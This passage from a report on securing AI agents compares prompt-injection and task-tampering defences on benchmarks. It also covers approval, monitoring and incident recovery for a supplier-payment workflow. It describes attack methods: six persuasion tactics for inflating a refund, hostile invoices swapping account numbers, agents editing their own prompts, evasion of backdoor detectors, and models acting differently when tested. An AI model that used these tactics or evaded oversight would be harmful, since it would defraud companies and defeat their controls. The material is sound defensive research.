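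Ma and colleagues examined all 51 fixed attacks that got past ROPE across two benchmarks and four models. In 23, the harm was in the agent's reply to the user, such as a recommendation for a hotel that the attacker wanted to promote. In 21, the agent put harmful content in a message to a legitimate recipient. In the other 7, the user had let untrusted text alone determine a sensitive value.

That last situation also caused most of the refusals of honest tasks. One user asked the agent to fetch and pay an electricity bill. The payee's account number appeared only on the bill, so ROPE refused, as it would have if a thief had changed the number. The bracket invoice would pass because the company already has the supplier's account on record, but a new supplier's first invoice would be refused.

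### Amazon's test of task tampering

Most tests of these designs use attacks that add an unwanted task. In *Beyond Instruction Override*, an Amazon study, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) tested only task tampering, in which the agent does its assigned job but gets one detail wrong. They define an attack as content from a source that has no authority over the decision, and in each case the user's request determines which source does.

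In one case, an agent has to resolve a dispute over a damaged item, and the user tells it to base the refund on the order record. The record authorises $899.99, but the buyer's evidence claims $1,074.99. The buyer can press for the higher figure in six ways. He can simply demand it, invent a policy that adds repair costs, or warn that a smaller refund will cause a chargeback. He can also claim that the system can't process a smaller refund, that the figure on the screen leaves out a repair allowance, or that the authorised total is already $1,074.99.

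Zhang and colleagues designed 111 cases and kept the 90 that passed review by two people. Of these, 28 take place in an office, 31 in a software project and 31 in an online marketplace. They wrote 1,433 attacks, of which 1,343 use one kind of argument each and 90, one per case, are compound attacks that combine several. They ran every attack once on each of five models: DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5, GLM-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. That makes 7,165 attacked runs for each defence. The table gives averages over the five models.

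| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 95.3% | 83.7% |
| Spotlighting | 15.6% | 98.7% | 85.8% |
| Sandwich | 10.4% | 98.5% | 89.4% |
| DRIFT, detection and removal only | 6.6% | 98.0% | 93.3% |
| DRIFT, with plan checks | 7.0% | 88.9% | 83.4% |
| Progent | 15.4% | 74.9% | 65.0% |
| ARGUS | 9.8% | 78.9% | 69.8% |
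| CaMeL | 1.3% | 13.3% | 13.9% |

ARGUS allows an action only if it is supported by the user's request or by outside content that ARGUS does not flag as suspicious. Zhang and colleagues did not test FIDES.

Progent's result is hardly distinguishable from having no defence. It showed a reduction of 1.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 4.0 points to an increase of 0.6. Yet Progent prevented about a fifth of the ordinary work.

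A tampered refund is still a call to the refund tool, which the task requires, so a rule that permits refunds permits it too. A rule could check that the amount is a positive number, but not that it is correct, because the correct amount is in the order record, which nobody had read when the model wrote the rules. In the part of the test that Zhang and colleagues traced in detail, Progent's rules blocked 5 of the 64 tampered calls that GLM-5 attempted and 3 of the 52 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted. DRIFT's plan checks blocked 3 of 57 for the two models together. All 11 blocks came from checks on a call's arguments, and none came from checks on the choice of tool.

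Detection and removal worked best among the defences that left the agent useful, but it was much more effective against some attacks than others. The success rate of direct demands fell from 15.0% to 2.4%, while that of false statements about the current state, such as the claim that the authorised total is already higher, fell only from 18.6% to 12.1%. These statements look like ordinary evidence, and the filter deleted far fewer of them. An attacker who knew this would choose false statements, but none of the payloads in these runs had been revised in response to the defence.

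CaMeL resisted all six kinds about equally well because its policies required important values, such as an amount or a recipient, to come from trusted fields, regardless of the argument used. Zhang and colleagues wrote those policies and decided which fields to trust, so the figures describe their adaptation and not CaMeL in general. Different policies might have let through more of the ordinary tasks, and perhaps more attacks.

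The 1.3% figure is also low partly because the agent did so little. CaMeL completed 60 of 450 ordinary runs, and it can't issue a false refund when it doesn't issue any. The source check would have stopped the false refund even if the agent had done more, but we can't tell from the test how much of the reduction came from the check.

Zhang and colleagues tested a much simpler measure, adding a paragraph to the prompt that named the authoritative sources in each setting. Attack success fell to 8.9%, with no loss of performance on ordinary work. They warn that the measure may help less elsewhere, because the paragraph states the same principle they used to build the test cases. It also depends on the model obeying the paragraph.

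### Why CaMeL's usefulness varies so much

CaMeL completed 13% of ordinary tasks in Amazon's test and none in AgentDyn, but Foerster and colleagues describe it as effective on AgentDojo, the benchmark its designers tested it on. The tasks explain much of this gap. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require a change of plan, so an error-free planner that fixes every step in advance could complete the other 91, or 94% of the total. AgentDojo's tools also return tidy data, and a typical plan calls about five of them.

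In AgentDyn, a planner that can't see the outside instructions has nothing to plan from. Amazon's cases specify which source determines the decision, which should suit CaMeL better, but the agent often has to weigh evidence before it acts. In one dispute, it must judge whether a buyer's measurements of a camera contradict the listing. CaMeL did worst in the marketplace, where such judgements are common, completing 5.8% of ordinary tasks. It completed 23.2% in the software project.

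The planner's ability mattered too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 21.1% of the ordinary tasks under CaMeL and DeepSeek V3.1 completed only 6.7%, although both completed over 94% without it. Better models may therefore complete more tasks under CaMeL, but they can't complete those in which the policy forbids the only source of a necessary value.

### Which workflows can bear these designs

Sandboxes and permission modes are already in commercial products. The evidence for CaMeL, Progent and ROPE comes from simulated workplaces and doesn't show how much work it takes to write and maintain policies for a real company's tools. One of CaMeL's designers, Ilia Shumailov, now works at AI Sequrity Company, which suggests some commercial interest but doesn't show that anyone has deployed the design.

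A workflow can operate under strict control if people know its steps in advance and every value that could do harm is in a record that outsiders can't edit. Paying for brackets meets both conditions. The clerk's usual request, "process today's supplier invoices", can become a loop over the company's open orders that takes the account and the amount from the company's own database. If 3% of 10,000 invoices don't fit, because the supplier is new or the totals differ, the clerk handles 300 by hand, which takes 25 hours at five minutes each. A company with work this regular may not need an agent, only ordinary code that uses a model to extract the total.

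Resolving disputes meets only the second condition. The agent has to read both parties' evidence, and no plan written beforehand can include what it will find. But a programmer can still limit the result. If the refund tool looks up the authorised amount itself and refuses anything higher, the buyer can't get $1,074.99, whichever of the six arguments he uses. He may still win a dispute he should have lost, but he can then get at most $899.99.

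General assistants and coding agents usually meet neither condition. They work out what to do as they go, and much of the information they need comes from untrusted sources. Least privilege, sandboxes and outbound limits still reduce the harm, and a source check such as ROPE's can protect the few arguments whose proper values are on record. For decisions that no fixed rule can cover, Xiang and colleagues would let a model judge, but it would see only a short structured description of the proposed change, not the raw outside text. Even a perfect judge could not settle some cases. If a web page tells a coding agent to install an unfamiliar package that seems relevant to the task, the agent has to ask, because the right answer may depend on company policy or on how much risk the user accepts.

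## Change control, approval, monitoring and recovery

A program that compares account numbers protects the bracket payment only while nobody has tampered with the program, the supplier records it reads or the software packages it depends on. A company therefore has to control changes to all of these. It also has to decide which actions need a person's approval, look for errors that got through, and be able to recover from an attack.

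### Pinned versions, signatures and waiting

Installation software often fetches the newest version of a package by default. A developer can pin a package by naming the exact version and preferably its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anybody alters the file. Pinning protected the LiteLLM customers who used its official image. It doesn't help if the package was already malicious when the company chose it, and it keeps out security fixes until somebody updates the pin.

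A publisher can also sign a release with a secret key, so that anyone can check where it came from. As the Nx attack showed, a signature is useful only if the installer rejects packages without one. A signature would not have helped with Amazon Q, because Amazon itself published the altered release.

Waiting a week before installing updates would have avoided the altered versions of Nx, Cline and LiteLLM, none of which was available for more than about eight hours. A week would have been barely long enough for Amazon Q. These cases probably make waiting look better than it is, since they include only tampering that somebody noticed. Waiting also depends on other people installing the update first, as FutureSearch did when LiteLLM's malware crashed its computer. Urgent security fixes need an exception, which an attacker could exploit by labelling a malicious update urgent.

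The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other cyber agencies, recommends keeping an approved list of tools and versions and checking it regularly. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes directories of vetted tools and a sandbox for testing other tools before they get real data. If a tool runs on its maker's server, a company can't pin the code, but the company's harness can compare the tool's description with a saved copy and stop if the text has changed. A pinned skill can still change its behaviour if it fetches instructions from elsewhere, as the ClawHub skill that recommended financial products did.

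A company that runs a downloaded model can check the hash of the weights. A company that rents a model can ask for a dated version if the vendor offers one, but has to trust the vendor not to change it. In both cases, pinning the version also keeps any backdoor already in the model.

### An inventory, two reviewers and separate credentials

According to SC Media, OWASP recommends keeping a signed, up-to-date list of models and components, called an AI bill of materials. The list lets a company find out in minutes whether it uses a package that has just appeared in the news, though it doesn't stop an attack. It has to match what is running. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes nine agents at a healthcare technology company that had come to run different versions of the same software, with security measures on some machines but not others.

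The system prompt, the payment policy, the list of approved tools and the suppliers' bank details are short texts that one dishonest employee could alter. If a second person must approve each change, that employee needs an accomplice or an inattentive colleague. Software has to enforce the rule, or someone can bypass it, as happened with the change to Grok's prompt in May 2025. The rule also has to cover agents, because some can edit their own instructions. Maiti notes that agents built on OpenClaw can do this, so a hostile email might change the prompt without any employee's help.

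Separate credentials for each workflow limit what a thief can do with a stolen one, and let a company cancel it without stopping the other workflows. Maiti describes a company's fleet of agents in which one agent's start-up file contained 12 access keys, and any program on another agent's machine could read all of that agent's credentials. The company's new design keeps the keys in a small separate program, which receives the agent's requests, adds the key and forwards them to the outside service. A subverted agent can't steal the key, but it can still make any request that the program allows. The evidence, the company's own account of a 90-day deployment, shows that the design can run in production but not how well it resists a determined attacker.

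The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical case similar to the bracket workflow. A company gives a procurement agent broad access to email, contracts and financial systems. An attacker compromises a minor tool the agent uses, then alters contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because every action carries the agent's identity. Separate credentials for the tool and the payment system would have limited this attack, but a compromised tool that only reads invoices could still return a false total.

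### How often people approve by habit

Many workflows rely on a person to catch whatever the software misses. The best data on how well this works come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. By default, it used to ask for approval before every file change and shell command (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). Users accepted 93% of these prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026).

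A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. If only one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. To measure attention, a tester has to include commands known to be dangerous.

Anthropic tested whether people reject dangerous commands in permission prompts, using 1,053 paid professional testers who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic approver, a separate model that judges each action, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

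The testers had less at stake than people working on their own projects, and Anthropic was comparing the testers with a product it wanted to make the default. An accounts clerk who knows her suppliers may also do much better with payments than a programmer does with shell commands. But the gap is very large, and the decline over a session suggests that adding more prompts makes each one less useful.

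Users also turn off permission prompts. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a permission prompt. Most of these rules were broad enough to allow nearly any program to run. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off.

### What an automatic approver can judge

Anthropic's automatic approver reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. The harness first removes documents and the agent's own explanations, so that a hostile document or a persuasive explanation cannot influence the decision. In tests Anthropic reported at launch, the approver wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In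 most of the misses Anthropic examined, the approver identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to.

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, later tested the approver with synthetic attacks. The approver's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic improved it. In another test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against its newest models with the approver on, but only 0.09% succeeded against those models without it, so the result shows little about the approver.

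This design suits an agent that is about to delete files or publish private code, where the action itself looks wrong. It would probably allow the bracket theft, because the clerk typed "process today's supplier invoices" and the approver would see a payment with an account number but not where the number came from. Anthropic acknowledges the same limit for an agent that cancels a computing job using a job number the user never mentioned. The furniture company would still need software that checks the account number against the company's records.

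### Approvals worth asking for

Suppose the furniture company processes 10,000 invoices a year. If the clerk approves every payment, she makes about 40 decisions a working day, nearly all of them routine. If software releases the payments that match the company's records and sends her the 3% that don't, she makes about six decisions a week and has time to phone a supplier. Automatic release is safe only if the records are correct, so any change to a supplier's bank details needs its own approval, including a call to the supplier at the number already on file.

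The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise that system designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Otherwise an attacker could persuade the agent that a payment was too routine to need approval. They suggest sorting actions by impact, likelihood and how easily someone can reverse them. The company could let the workflow draft a reply to a supplier without approval, since the clerk can delete the draft, but a bank transfer to a new account needs approval.

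If the clerk approving a payment sees only the model's summary, a hostile invoice can change both the payment and its description. Ordinary code should fill the approval screen from the company's records, showing the account on file next to the account in the payment, the date the record last changed, the order total and the quantity delivered. The system must then release exactly the payment she saw, so that nothing can change it after she approves it.

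The evidence for this design is mostly indirect. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests, which suggests that people engage more with a few large questions. But they may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach. The testers in Anthropic's experiment saw only the text of a command, so the result doesn't show how much better a clerk would do when shown two account numbers side by side. The company can measure that by planting false account numbers.

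### Catching quiet corruption

Every night, a separate program could compare each payment with the purchase order, the delivery record and the account on file. It should have its own read-only credentials and get these records without using the model. It should also check that every invoice received has led to a payment or a message to the clerk, because a subverted model can do harm by failing to act.

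The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also suggest using redundant agents to check each other's work. If the agents read the same invoice, this is weaker than checking against records, because one payload may fool both agents even if they run on different models.

Summaries and recommendations are harder to check because there may be no record of the right answer. A reviewer can compare a random sample with the original documents, but this works poorly against a targeted attack. If an attacker corrupts 10 of 10,000 summaries and a reviewer reads 5% of them, the chance of seeing even one corrupted summary is about 40%. It makes sense to sample more heavily where a false summary would do the most harm.

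Planted test cases show whether these checks work. The company can send a false invoice through the ordinary mailbox each week, with the payment held back. It should look like any other invoice, because models sometimes behave differently when they seem to be being tested. The share of planted errors the clerk catches also affects what the company can conclude from its operating record. The 1.1% upper bound on the success rate of 300 identified attacks assumed that she caught 90%. If she caught only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, the bound would be about 7.4%.

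To investigate an alarm, the company needs to know what the model had read before it acted. The Frontier Model Forum recommends the harness as a place for logging and for enforcing rules, since the agent's actions pass through it. Full logs can be very large and repetitive, so the harness can store each document once and record only the documents' hashes in each run, in the order the model received them. This shows which text came before a payment, though not which text caused it. The agent must not have permission to edit the log.

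The company should also repeat its attack tests after every change to the model, prompt or tools, including changes meant to improve security. When Anthropic strengthened its approver, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Testing only new attacks would not have revealed that 2%.

A company can use an agent to look for faults in its other agents. An audit agent found four serious problems in the fleet that Maiti describes. But the audit agent could connect to every machine in the fleet, so an attacker who compromised it would have a way to reach the rest.

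### Stopping the workflow and cleaning up

Suppose the real bracket supplier phones to say that it hasn't received its $5,000, and the clerk finds an unfamiliar account number on the payment. The company could respond as follows:

1. Stop the workflow from outside the model. A switch in the harness blocks every tool call, and the accounting system holds any payments that the workflow has prepared but nobody has released. The company asks its bank to recall the money.
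2. Copy the logs, memory and document store before anyone changes them.
3. Revoke the workflow's credentials, then try the old ones to confirm that they no longer work, since it is easy to delete the wrong one, as Cline did.
4. Find the text that caused the payment, and every run that read it.
5. Restore the memory and document store to a copy from before that text arrived, and rebuild the search index. Add back later entries that don't derive from it.
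6. Run the affected invoices again on the clean system and compare the results with what the company actually paid or reported.
7. Fix the way in, repeat the attack tests, and restart with a lower payment limit.

The fourth step can be the hardest. Suppose two runs opened the thief's email and one of them saved a false note. Eleven later runs retrieved the note, and one of those wrote a supplier report that another four runs read. A search for the email alone finds 2 of the 17 affected runs. The company has to trace everything those two runs wrote, find the runs that read it, and do the same for those runs until it finds no more. It also needs to search for the thief's account number and sending address, because he may have sent other emails with different wording.

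A run may have read the payload without obeying it, which is why the sixth step matters. Differences between the old and new results may reveal altered totals or missing complaints that nobody had noticed. These steps don't recover stolen data or remove a backdoor from the model.

The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum introduction*, part of the Australian government's AI standard, also recommends kill switches and a return to the last known safe state. This advice is sensible, but there is little evidence about how well companies can follow it. A company could gather some by running a drill in which one employee plants a harmless false note and others time how long they take to find every run that read it.

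### The official and industry guidance of 2026

CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced the joint guidance on 1 May. The Frontier Model Forum's brief followed in June and OWASP's new list of risks in August. All three recommend limiting what an agent can access and do in case someone subverts it. OWASP advises designers to expect an attacker to eventually get past the model's own defences, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. The Forum warns against relying on detection alone. The joint guidance and the Forum's brief also recommend logs, adversarial testing and human approval for high-stakes actions.

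The six agencies and the Frontier Model Forum differ on how much to delegate. The agencies say organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The furniture company would have trouble fitting automatic payments under that rule, even with strict checks. The Forum, whose members sell these systems, treats delegation as a trade-off between security and usefulness. It is also more doubtful about approval, and warns that prompts people click through may create an "illusion of oversight", a concern that Anthropic's experiment supports.

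OWASP ranks supply chain risks fourth and data and model poisoning fifth, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. Practitioners voted prompt injection first, but it would not have made the top ten on recorded incidents alone. This was the first time the organisers had incident data to compare with the vote. ReversingLabs reports that the organisers collected 7,714 incidents, 6,639 of them detailed enough to classify. OWASP explains the difference between the vote and the incident data by saying that companies work hard to stop injection, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. That may be true, but the data would also fit a threat that few criminals have tried to use.

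The US standards agency, NIST, offered less that was specific to agents. Campus Technology's *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (2025) describes NIST's plan to adapt its existing catalogue of security controls to several uses of AI, including single agents and groups of agents. In February 2026, NIST announced an initiative on agent standards that prioritises identity, authorisation and security. In March, Maiti wrote that NIST had not yet published guidance on implementing them.

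Agreement among these organisations is weak evidence that their advice works, because they draw on many of the same sources and on one another. Researchers have tested some of the advice. Source checks did well in simulations, filters often failed against adaptive attackers, and human approval did badly in Anthropic's experiment. The evidence for pinning comes from a few real attacks, and support for inventories, two-person review and recovery plans comes mainly from experience with other software. The six agencies concede that current methods for evaluating agents can miss critical problems.

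### Defences by entry point

In the table, "strong" means a defence worked in tests against attackers who adapt. "Moderate" means it worked in tests with fixed attacks or in recorded incidents, and "weak" means the case for it rests mostly on reasoning.

| Entry point | Defences that apply | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming content | Models trained to resist injection; checks that sensitive values come from company records; a few well-designed approvals | Strong for source checks, but only in simulated workplaces. Moderate for training, since the best attackers still succeed in some scenarios. Weak for approvals |
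| Document store | Limited edit rights; two-person review; saved versions | Weak. Experiments show that the attack works, but not how often review stops it |
| Memory | A recorded source for every note; dated copies; no bank details taken from memory | Weak. Injection defences gave only partial protection in tests |
| Tool or skill | An approved list; pinned files; comparison of descriptions with saved copies; outbound limits | Weak. ClawHub's scanners missed malicious skills |
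| Software dependency | Pinned versions and hashes; required signatures; a waiting period; separate credentials | Moderate for pinning and waiting, from a few recorded attacks. Weak for the others |
| System prompt | Two-person review that software enforces; saved versions; no editing by the agent | Weak. Somebody avoided xAI's review |
| Training data | Filtering by the developer; backdoor scans; source checks on the model's actions | Moderate for scans that look for known kinds of backdoor. Weak for filtering |
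| Model weights | A hash or signature from the developer; backdoor scans; source checks on the model's actions | A hash reliably reveals a changed file, but not a backdoor that the developer put there. Moderate for scans, although an attacker who trained against one detector evaded it every time |
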